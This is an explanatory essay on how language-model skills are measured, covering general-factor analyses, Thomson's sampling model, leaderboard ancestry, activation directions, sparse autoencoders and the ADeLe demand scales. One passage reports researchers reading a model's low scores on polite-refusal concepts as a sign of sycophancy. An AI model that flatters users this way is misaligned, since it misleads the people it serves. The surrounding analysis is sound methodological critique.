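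Rotation alone could also produce the split into 41% and 37%, so the split doesn't show that the general factor has gone. In the earlier example with algebra, physics, summaries and stories, the general ability explained about 70% of the shared variance in one description, and the two skills explained 50% each in the other. Kearns also allows his factors to correlate, so a general ability could remain as a correlation between them. Model size explains 38% of the variance in his first factor and 55% in his second, which by itself would make the two correlate at roughly 0.46.

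He also relies on AIC and BIC, two measures of how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Both favour including size. This is good evidence that a language model's size helps predict its test scores, but people who believe in a real general ability would expect that too, just as they would expect a child's age to help predict how well the child reads.

In his other test, Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used those estimates and the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for a rival based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. His model beat the rival on 12 of the 19 subtasks.

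The advantage over the rival method was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). That test seems to have ignored that both methods predicted the same subtasks. Comparing the published errors subtask by subtask gives a *p* of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. About 70% of the difference comes from one subtask, which involves working out when someone was free during a day. Even a clear win would not have shown that the size term made the difference, because the rival method also differed in using raw scores and principal components.

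The 3.56 for size alone is more informative. If the main component were only a stand-in for parameter count, we would not expect the components to predict so much better than parameter count. Some of their advantage comes from using five numbers instead of one. But that advantage and the remaining correlation of 0.48 together suggest that the general factor reflects more than parameter count.

### Training as well as size

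The general factor might still reflect only scale, because parameter count is a crude measure of scale. If two models each have 8 billion parameters but one was trained on seven times as much text, Kearns's size term is the same for both.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. This is roughly six times the parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A scaling law is an equation that relates such resources to performance. Researchers usually find one by training a series of models, which is expensive, but Ruan and colleagues used 77 existing models from 21 families, such as Llama 2, which comes in three sizes. They ran PCA on the models' benchmark scores. The first component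 explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%.

They treat these three components as a model's capabilities, $S_m$, and relate them to its compute $C_m$ and to its error rate $E_m$ on some other task:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \log\frac{E_m}{1 - E_m} \approx \beta^\top S_m + \alpha$$

The subscript *f* means that each family has its own values of θ and ν, so families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The second equation is the same for every family.

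Within model families, log compute explained over 90% of the variance in the first component. Most families have only a few sizes, and a straight line often fits three or four rising points well, so the high percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. It still suggests that scaling up a single training recipe mostly moves models along the general factor.

Compute was a much poorer predictor between families. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones on tasks such as unscrambling words. The components predicted these results far better than compute did. The researchers also published predictions in advance and later checked them against 20 new models, a safeguard that few studies of discovered skills have. Two models with equal compute can evidently differ in general capability, perhaps because one had better training data.

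If scale acted only through a single ability, every skill should also respond to it in the same proportions. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, let parameters and training text affect each skill separately:

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log s + \beta_{k2}\log t + \beta_{k3}\log s \log t$$

Here *s* is the number of parameters, *t* is the number of training tokens, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is how efficiently family *i* produces skill *k*. The equation has much the same form as Kearns's model, which came later. With three skills, reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended heavily on both parameters and training tokens. Training models to follow instructions greatly improved instruction following but had no consistent effect on reasoning. These differences suggest that the general factor combines several abilities with partly different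 causes. However, the instruction-following skill was no longer recognizable when the researchers allowed four skills instead of three.

### Thomson's thousand small abilities

The correlation that remains after controlling for size could come from a general ability, but it doesn't have to. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, credit the psychologist Godfrey Thomson with realizing this as early as 1914. Thomson supposed that the mind has a great many small, independent abilities, and that each test draws on a random selection of them.

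Suppose a language model has 1,000 such abilities. It might be better or worse at keeping track of names, adding single digits, noticing the word "not" and so on, and being good at one tells us nothing about the others. Each test uses a random 64% of them, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those it uses. The correlation between two tests then follows in three steps:

1. Each test uses 640 abilities. If every ability has a variance of 1, the variance of each test is 640.
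2. Of the 640 abilities in the first test, about 64% are also in the second, which is 410. Only these shared abilities make the two scores rise and fall together, so the covariance is 410.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, 410 / 640, or 0.64.

This correlation of 0.64 matches the average that Kearns found before he controlled for size, yet the example contains no general ability. Factor analysis would still find one and give every test a loading of 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. More generally, tests that use shares *p* and *q* of the abilities correlate at √(*pq*), just as they would if their loadings on a general factor were √*p* and √*q*. For this to explain the correlation of 0.48 that remains among models of equal size, each test would need to use 48% of the abilities.

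This explanation seems to fit language models well. All 19 BBH subtasks require a model to read English and answer with a letter. A small model that can't match its answer to the right letter will score near chance on all of them, whatever else it can do. That one narrow failing could produce part of the general factor.

The simplest version of the theory can't be right for BBH, though. If there were 1,000 abilities and each test used a random 64% of them, nearly all correlations would lie between 0.62 and 0.66. Kearns's correlations ranged from 0.11, between "Sports understanding" and "Web of lies", to 0.93, between two subtasks that both involve looking up properties in a list. Tests must therefore overlap in a more organized way, with similar tests sharing more abilities. With that change, the theory can fit almost any set of positive correlations, which makes it hard to refute.

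Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, recounts that Thomson thought the general factor was "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". But Tredoux argues that Thomson's model is only an illustration and amounts to Spearman's theory of general intelligence from a different starting point. Tredoux has a point, because the factor in the example above tracks a model's total across the thousand abilities, and one could reasonably call a high total "general ability". But no single thing would underlie that total, so a developer could raise it only by improving many small abilities.

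Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, object that some verbal and nonverbal abilities in people appear to be anatomically or functionally independent, yet correlate. If the abilities share nothing, overlap can't explain the correlation. The equivalent finding for language models would be two tests that rely on separate parts of the network but whose scores still correlate.

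Test scores alone may never settle the dispute. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* tentatively suggests a possible statistical difference between them. If a few factors explain the scores, the expected scores on many tests must lie on a flat surface with only as many dimensions as there are factors, whereas Thomson's many abilities impose no such limit.

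### Abilities that help one another

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but help each other grow. For example, a child who reads better learns more mathematics from books, and knowing mathematics may help the child read about science.

A simplified version with two abilities shows how much correlation this can create. Let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the levels that a model would reach in each ability without any help, and suppose that these are unrelated and equally variable. Each ability then gains a fraction *m* of the other's level:

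$$x_1 = k_1 + m x_2 \qquad\qquad x_2 = k_2 + m x_1$$

Solving these equations gives a correlation of 2*m* / (1 + *m*²) between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is 0.64 when *m* is 0.36. With many abilities, much weaker help from each one would be enough to produce the same correlation.

Language models could plausibly develop like this, since a model that understands explanations better can learn more from the next textbook in its training data. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that looks like direct evidence. The researchers inferred from leaderboard scores that general reasoning supports instruction following, which supports advanced mathematics. They then trained three models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems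 rose.

But Jin and colleagues point out that the models may have become better at doing what the questions asked without becoming better at mathematics. In that case the two tests overlap, as Thomson would expect, and neither ability improved the other. The link from instruction following to mathematics held up when they added two more original models to the analysis. The rest of their chain is less secure, because the factor for general reasoning turned into a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following.

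### Thousands of models, far fewer cases

Most entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are existing base models that someone has trained a little further (fine-tuning) or merged with another model. Jin and colleagues traced 3,360 entries to their base models and found that 332 came from Qwen2.5-14B.

These 332 models share an architecture, a size and almost all of their training, so they are more like repeated measurements of one model than 332 independent cases. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases *N* related ones are worth, for the purpose of estimating an average, with the formula

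$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

where ρ is how closely the relatives resemble one another. If ρ is 0.5, the 332 models are worth about two independent ones. If it is 0.9, they are worth about 1.1.

AIC does not account for the relatedness of models, and BIC counts every model as a separate case, so Kearns's 4,395 models make small differences look far more certain than they are. His estimate of the effect of size has the same problem. All 332 relatives of Qwen2.5-14B have about 14 billion parameters, so they mostly add weight to a single point on the curve. If Qwen had unusually good training data, part of the benefit would be counted as an effect of size. Ilić and Gignac reduced the problem by removing near-duplicates, which cut 3,862 models to 591.

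Shared ancestry among models can also create a general factor. For example, a dataset might contain 100 fine-tuned copies of a strong model and 100 of a weak one. Within each group, reading and arithmetic scores are unrelated. But the strong model's copies score about 80% on both tests and the weak model's about 40%, so the two tests correlate strongly across all 200 copies. That correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two original models, so the 200 copies provide no more evidence for a general factor than the two originals would.

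The factors can depend on the base model. Jin and colleagues ran PCA separately on the scores of the descendants of eight common base models. For five of the base models, the first three components covered nearly the same dimensions, but those for Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the smallest Qwen2.5 differed markedly. The researchers also hid some of the scores of Qwen2.5-14B's descendants and predicted them from the remaining scores. Their predictions were more accurate when they used only scores from that model's descendants than when they used the whole leaderboard.

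*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same leaderboard while allowing for who had submitted each model and what it was derived from. About 40% of the variance in scores was linked to size and about 9% to the contributor. The paper also compared how well six possible structures predicted held-out answers, measured by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A general factor alone scored 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. But six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also scored 0.95. The general factor was needed to explain why the benchmarks correlate, but it contributed little to predicting answers once each benchmark had its own factor.

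### A useful number, whatever causes it

For many purposes, it doesn't matter what causes the general factor. A price index can help forecast wages even though it only summarizes thousands of prices. Krakauer notes that the general factor in people predicts education, job performance and health. Different sets of tests also give nearly the same general factor, with correlations above 0.95.

Epoch AI found that a single dimension closely reproduced language models' scores on the 39 benchmarks then in its index. Ruan and colleagues showed that a few such dimensions can also predict results on new tasks. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor had a much more consistent relationship with model size than raw benchmark scores did. On a scale where 1 means that size has the same effect for every kind of model, the value was 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for the raw scores.

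This is a good argument for using the general factor as a summary. A buyer choosing a model for mixed office work can use it without knowing what produces it, but a developer who wants to raise it needs to know, because what to try depends on the cause: a larger model, better data, practice at following formats, or work on whichever ability helps the others most.

### What would separate the explanations

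Each explanation makes a prediction that at least some of its rivals don't share.

| Explanation | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Size and training | Compare independently trained models of equal size and compute | The correlations mostly disappear |
| Shared ancestry | Keep one model per family | The correlations weaken sharply |
| Overlap between tests | Rewrite the tests to remove shared demands, such as answering with a letter | The rewritten tests correlate less |
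| Mutualism | Strengthen one ability early in training, then continue as usual | Other abilities start to improve faster |
| A general ability | Strengthen or disrupt one mechanism inside the network | All scores change in line with their loadings |

The test for a general ability is the easiest to misread, because disrupting whatever part of a network processes the question would also lower every score, and few people would call processing the question general intelligence. The tests would need to present problems that require the same reasoning in several forms, such as words, code and diagrams, so that they don't all depend on the same way of processing the question.

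One check that needs no new training is to look only at the 332 descendants of Qwen2.5-14B. They have nearly the same size and the same original training, so neither can explain a general factor among them. If their scores on different tests still rise and fall together, the cause might be a general ability that fine-tuning strengthens, or only careless fine-tuning that damages everything at once. Comparing each descendant with the original would help distinguish the two, because a damaged model would score below the original on every test.

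Separating the effect of size from that of training data takes more work, because developers usually increase both together. Someone would have to train many small models from scratch and independently vary the number of parameters, the amount of text and the mix of subjects.

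## Can skills be found in a model's internal activity?

Test scores show which models succeed on which questions, but not what happens inside a network as it answers. Some researchers therefore look for categories in the network's internal activity. These may differ from the categories a person would choose. For example, a person might sort mathematics problems into algebra, geometry and probability, while the network's activity might differ mainly between solutions that manipulate symbols and solutions that argue in words. Training the network on geometry problems would then mix two quite different kinds of example.

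Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* that the skill categories used to change a particular model should come from that model. A written taxonomy gives every model the same categories, and grouping questions by wording relies on a separate embedding model.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

An early attempt used gradients, the signals that adjust a network during training. For any one prediction, the *gradient* is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the error would change if that parameter changed. If a network uses the same internal machinery for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*:

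$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the two lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and learn the most frequently useful ones first. To look for quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model had predicted confidently and correctly, and sorted them into 400 groups by clustering the model's gradients on those tokens. In one group, the tokens continued a numerical sequence, whatever the next number was. In most groups, the predicted token was always the same, but after reading the examples, the researchers judged that the predictions usually shared a reason too.

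Their theory also predicts how quickly the groups should shrink from the largest to the smallest. The predicted slope on a logarithmic plot was about −1.08, and they measured −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The result is consistent with the theory, but with this much uncertainty, many other results would be too. The method assumes that each prediction depends on a single quantum, which Michaud and colleagues say is likely unrealistic, and it takes too much computation to use on large models. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly errors fall as training continues.

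### Skills as directions

Kang and colleagues use activations, which are cheaper to collect. They studied Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models from 2024, as follows:

1. The model reads a worked solution to a mathematics problem. Every layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token. The program joins the lists from all the layers and averages them over the tokens, which leaves one very long list per solution.
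2. It does this for 50,000 solutions, which stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 had written.
3. PCA finds the main directions along which the solutions differ, all at right angles to one another. The researchers used ten directions for Llama and five for Qwen.
4. GPT-5 reads the solutions at the two ends of each direction and names both ends, giving 20 "skills" for Llama and 10 for Qwen.

Llama's first direction runs from "symbolic calculus derivations" to "conceptual discrete reasoning", such as arguments about graphs. Solutions from different mathematical subjects did not separate along this direction, which supports the idea that human categories can miss a major distinction in the activations.

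The differences between the two models are less clear. In both models, the first direction has symbolic calculus at one end and discrete problems at the other. Kang and colleagues point out that calculus is at the positive end in Llama and the negative end in Qwen, but the sign of a direction is arbitrary. The second directions are also almost the same, running from elementary calculation to advanced theory.

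The activations were also recorded while Llama read solutions that other models wrote, so a direction can show that Llama represents calculus differently from graph theory without showing that Llama can solve problems in either.

### Choosing training data by direction

To test whether the directions are useful, Kang and colleagues ranked the 50,000 solutions along each one and trained Llama separately on the top half and the bottom half. Because full training takes a lot of compute, they also tried smaller pilot runs with 1,000 examples per skill. Across Llama's 20 skills, the pilot scores correlated at 0.73 with the final scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, so the pilots are a reasonable way to choose a direction.

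This table compares training on random examples with training on examples from the chosen direction. AMC consists of competition problems, which are harder than the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Model | Training examples | MATH-500 | AMC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 1,000 | 30.6% → 34.5% | 5.6% → 6.8% | 76.0% → 77.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 25,000 | 41.4% → 49.3% | 11.8% → 15.4% | 69.0% → 70.8% |
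| Qwen2.5-3B | 10,000 | 50.0% → 60.8% | 20.0% → 28.0% | 86.0% → 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25,000 | 51.5% → 54.8% | 20.3% → 23.6% | 70.5% → 73.4% |

The paper's headline gains, up to 20% on MATH-500 and 41% on AMC, are relative to the starting scores. Llama's MATH-500 score rose 7.9 percentage points, from 41.4% to 49.3%. The 41% seems to come from a different direction, which raised Llama's AMC score from 11.8% to 16.6%.

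Kang and colleagues also compared their method with several others. For Qwen, the strongest alternative was training on examples that GPT-4o mini had written to target skills defined by people. This gave an average of 56.3% over the three tests, compared with 57.8% for the chosen direction. The worked solutions in the two sets came from different sources, so the gap may have little to do with how the skills were defined. A simpler method trained Llama on the half of the same pool that a language model had rated more difficult. That produced about half of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on AMC. For Qwen, however, training on the difficult half gave a lower average than training on a random half.

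The control was a random set of examples, not a random direction. This matters because, for six of Llama's ten directions, training on either half gave a better MATH-500 score than training on a random half. The 20 halves averaged 44.0%, compared with 41.4% for random examples, so about a third of the 7.9-point gain was available, on average, without knowing which direction or end to choose. Some of the rest may be luck, because the chosen skill had the best MATH-500 score of all 20, and the pilots appear to have used the same test questions.

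Kang and colleagues have some evidence that Llama doesn't learn more from just any set of similar examples. When they split the pool into two halves using text embeddings, Llama scored only 30.5% and 41.3% on MATH-500 after training on those halves. The activations therefore seem to contain something useful for choosing data that the embeddings lack. But we don't know whether random directions through the same activations would work as well as these ten.

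GPT-5 named the winning skill "speculative, ad hoc reasoning" because the solutions at that extreme often contained guessed answers to problems with missing information. The name probably fits the few extreme solutions that GPT-5 read but not most of the 25,000 that Llama trained on, since it would be strange if learning to guess had made Llama better at mathematics.

Kang and colleagues also report that directions found in Llama were about as useful for choosing Qwen's training data as Qwen's own directions. This would weaken the case for looking for skills in the model one wants to train. However, the three scores for Llama's directions are identical to those listed elsewhere for one of Qwen's, so the scores may be a copying error.

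### Steering along a direction

*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the network's activations while it writes an answer. Kang and colleagues steered Llama with its first direction and measured how many MATH-500 problems it solved on a single attempt and how many it solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Steering strength | Towards calculus: one attempt | Towards calculus: eight attempts | Away from calculus: one attempt | Away from calculus: eight attempts |
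|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 71.0% | 41.4% | 71.0% |
| 0.1 | 42.3% | 75.1% | 41.8% | 73.1% |
| 0.2 | 43.1% | 75.8% | 41.8% | 72.7% |
| 0.3 | 42.8% | 74.5% | 41.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 72.5% | 39.8% | 73.1% |

The largest gain was 4.8 points, in the eight-attempt score. Steering *away* from symbolic calculus also raised that score at every strength, by up to 3.2 points. If the direction represented a skill that these problems need, steering away from it should have lowered the score. Perhaps a small push in any direction makes the eight attempts more varied, and so more likely to include a right answer. Steering along random directions of the same length would test this.

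Steering Llama one way along the direction steadily lowered the entropy of its answers, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, and steering it the other way steadily raised the entropy. The direction therefore seems to control something more like a style of writing than a mathematical skill.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

PCA gives at most as many directions as the activations have numbers, and Kang and colleagues kept only a few. A network may represent many more things than its activations have numbers. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, it can do so by using a separate but overlapping direction for each thing, which causes little confusion as long as only a few directions are in use at once.

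A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It works like this:

1. The *encoder* takes one activation, *h*, and turns it into a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every number is zero. In a common version called TopK, it keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.
2. The *decoder* has one direction for each position in *z*. It multiplies each direction by the matching number and adds them up, to give an approximation $\hat h$ of the original activation.
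3. Training adjusts both parts to make $\hat h$ close to *h* while keeping *z* mostly zeros.
4. A language model reads passages in which a given position is active and writes a label for it. The position and its direction together are called a *feature*.

In symbols,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where σ sets most of the numbers to zero. The original version of the method minimizes

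$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_j z_j$$

so a larger α means fewer active features and a rougher approximation.

Nothing in this procedure refers to skills, so a feature might respond to percent signs, legal citations or polite refusals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, reconstructing activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every text about ratios in the data also involved division, an autoencoder might well learn one feature for both.

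### Scoring a model concept by concept

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, first posted in December 2025 and accepted at the ICML conference in 2026, uses these features to build a skill map. It treats each feature as a concept. For every question, it calculates the concept's average activation per token, $s_{c,i}$. The model's score on the concept in one benchmark is an average of its results, $m_i$, that gives more weight to questions where the concept is more active:

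$$\chi_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Suppose a concept has an activation of 0.6 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right, and is inactive on every other question. The model's score on that concept is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. The method then averages the scores over the benchmarks. It also measures how well a benchmark covers each concept by comparing the concept's total activation with the average for all concepts.

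The researchers applied this to five open models, including Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The main set of ten benchmarks covers factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Their most detailed results are for Llama, whose autoencoder has over 45,000 concepts.

The coverage results are more straightforward. The most heavily covered concepts included discussions of English football. The benchmarks missed 314 concepts entirely, including the assistant explaining why it needs more information. Individually, AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, did not cover "the need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". The researchers also found little about computer security in the programming test SWE-Bench. None of its twelve source projects is a security project, which is consistent with that result and can be checked without the autoencoder.

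The map of Llama's own weaknesses is harder to interpret. Llama scored highest on concepts such as loops in programming and expressions of commitment to help, and lowest on concepts such as politely refusing requests and keeping professional boundaries. The researchers take this contrast as a sign of sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. They also list low scores on dates, palindromes and addition, which earlier work had identified as weaknesses, and describe appeals to intuition as a previously unstudied weakness.

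None of the ten benchmarks appears to be designed to test polite refusal. A low score on that concept means that Llama often failed questions whose text activated it, not that Llama was asked to refuse and did it badly. When a language model judged which of Llama's concepts were relevant to each benchmark, it accepted between 4.9% and 34.5% of them. The paper says that activating a concept isn't the same as being capable of it, and that a concept may score badly because it is active on the hardest questions.

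Recovering known weaknesses is also an easy test to pass, because with so many concepts to search, a reader may find a low-scoring one that matches almost any weakness in the literature. A stricter test would be to list the known weaknesses in advance, pick the matching concepts by their labels, and then check where their scores rank.

In one of several checks, the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a fifth of the questions each time, and the model scores typically varied by only 0.014. In another, they removed the 100 questions most closely tied to the lowest-scoring concepts, and the median score rose by 1.3%. But a concept scores badly because the model failed the questions that activate it, so removing those questions would raise the score even if the concepts were meaningless.

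They also analysed Llama's results using the activations and autoencoder of another model, Gemma 2 2B, and found similar themes. This helps anyone whose model has no autoencoder. It also suggests that the themes depend on the questions at least as much as on anything specific to Llama.

### Two pairs of axes for the same activations

Even when an intervention works, it may not identify the units that a network uses. Suppose each activation in a tiny network is two numbers, and four questions produce the values in the middle column below. The right-hand column describes the same activations using different axes, which point along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). On these axes, an activation (*x*, *y*) has the values 0.8*x* + 0.6*y* and −0.6*x* + 0.8*y*.

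| Question | First pair of axes | Second pair of axes |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5, 0 | 4, −3 |
| Physics | 4, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Chemistry | 0, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Biology | −3, 4 | 0, 5 |

Someone using the first pair would probably name the axes "algebra" and "chemistry" and describe physics as a mixture of the two. With the second pair, the axes would be "physics" and "biology", and algebra would be the mixture. Both descriptions keep all the information and the same distances between the questions. Preferring sparse descriptions doesn't help choose between the pairs, since each describes two questions with one nonzero number and the other two questions with two nonzero numbers.

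We can choose the axes as freely as when rotating factors, except that here we can also intervene. Suppose the score on a science test rises by 2 points for each unit of steering along the "algebra" axis and by 1 point for each unit along the "chemistry" axis. One unit along the "physics" axis then raises the score by 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 points, and one unit along the "biology" axis lowers it by 0.4 points. A researcher using the first pair of axes would report that algebra and chemistry both improve the score, while a researcher using the second pair would report that physics improves it and biology makes it slightly worse. Both would be right about the effects of steering, but neither would have shown that the network contains separate units for those subjects.

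When small effects add up in this way, half of all possible directions improve the score. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction among them would usually do very little, so beating one is a weak test. A more informative test would be to randomly rotate the directions PCA found within the subspace they span. If the rotated directions work as well, the subspace matters, but the individual PCA directions within it have no special status.

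A second experiment by Kang and colleagues shows that a method can succeed without the right axes. From 1,494 jailbreak prompts, they chose up to 100 whose activations were as far apart as possible and used them to train Mistral-7B to refuse such requests. On one set of 2,000 test requests, the model explicitly refused 498, compared with 461 after training on random prompts. It also refused more in the other eleven comparisons. The method used only the distances between activations, which don't change when the axes are rotated.

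### Different starting points, different features

Researchers can measure how much this freedom matters by training the same sparse autoencoder twice, changing only the random numbers it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features from two such runs. They counted a feature as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%.

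Many of the unshared features had labels that accurately predicted when they would be active, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia's activations, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. They conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

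Later results are more encouraging. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a consistency of 0.80, where 1 means matching features, by choosing the autoencoder's design carefully. This score measures average similarity, so it isn't directly comparable with a figure of 30% shared. Stability also depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, but almost none when 256 could be.

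Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the activations of GPT-2, an early language model. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction of the activations and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, which did little damage even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely unstable features are active.

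The unstable features also fell in much the same region of the activations in every run, though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with invented data. When several true features shared a two-dimensional region, the autoencoders found the region but not the original features, much as one could find the plane in the four-question example without knowing which axes to draw on it. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

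They then repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Most of the stable features disappeared, but a language model could still write labels that scored well. Testing stability can therefore reveal a failure even when the labels look plausible. To test the competency-gap map this way, it would be worth training a second autoencoder on Llama and checking whether "politely refusing requests" is still among the worst concepts.

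Stable features can still be the wrong ones if every run makes the same mistake. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by building synthetic activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. These autoencoders still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

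They also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. On a test of causal editing, which checks whether changing features changes a model's behaviour precisely, these autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that training found the right features, which is a reason to include random controls in any experiment that uses steering as evidence for a skill.

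Independent evidence can make an explanation of a model's internal activity much more convincing. Researchers at Anthropic give an example on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, they used a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. The sentences suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with replies still in the original language.

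## Do discovered categories do better than hand-built ones?

Discovered categories can change with the sample of models, the model that writes the tests or the random numbers an autoencoder starts from. Hand-built categories don't have these problems, but they may divide a model's abilities in the wrong places. A fair comparison must use the best hand-built taxonomies, which are more careful than the subject names on most leaderboards.

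### What a fixed list can do

The definitions in a hand-built taxonomy can stay the same while models change. If "theory of mind" means working out what other people believe and intend, evaluators can write harder questions for it every year and still measure the same thing. A discovered cluster has no such definition, so evaluators can only place a new question by checking which of the old questions it resembles.

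A hand-built list can also include skills that no dataset tests, which clustering can't find because it only groups existing questions. Fang and colleagues used their list of 91 subskills in 14 domains to look for gaps in research. They had several language models sort 15,934 papers from 2023 to 2025 by the abilities each one studied. Of these papers, 22.3% directly studied the meaning of language and 21.3% directly studied reasoning, but six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2%.

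In a typical domain, a single subskill appeared in 97.9% of the papers. Researchers may be ignoring the other subskills, or that one subskill may be so broad that nobody can study the domain without it. The counts are also of papers rather than test questions, so a domain with few papers could still have one excellent test.

Fang and colleagues arranged the domains in layers partly by when each ability appears in childhood, but gave more weight to whether one ability supports another. They placed moral reasoning above theory of mind, for example, because judging an action often requires working out what the person intended. These dependencies remain unvalidated and may not hold in models. Fang and colleagues observe that models can succeed at advanced reasoning while failing at counting or simple rules, which they call "ability inversion". This would be surprising if advanced abilities depended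 on basic ones in models as they do in people. One could test the link between moral reasoning and theory of mind by telling a model what each person intended and checking whether its moral judgements improve, much as Hu and colleagues did with the steps of complex tasks.

### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) turned a list of headings, which doesn't predict anything by itself, into a set of measuring scales. Their system, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), rates what a question demands on 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, which aren't skills, are *atypicality*, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or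 in textbooks, and *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. ADeLe also records a nineteenth number for how hard it is to guess the answer.

In one well-known puzzle, Sally looks for her marble in the basket where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it to a box. The puzzle might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

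The system measures a model's abilities as follows:

1. People write a rubric for each scale, with three example questions at every level.
2. GPT-4o applies the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that five people had agreed on.
3. The model under test answers all the questions. To measure one ability, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level.
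4. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rate at each level. The model's ability is, in most cases, the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, based on about 3,800 questions, 62% of which it answered correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same. Its ability also depends only on its own answers, so adding other models to the comparison doesn't change it.

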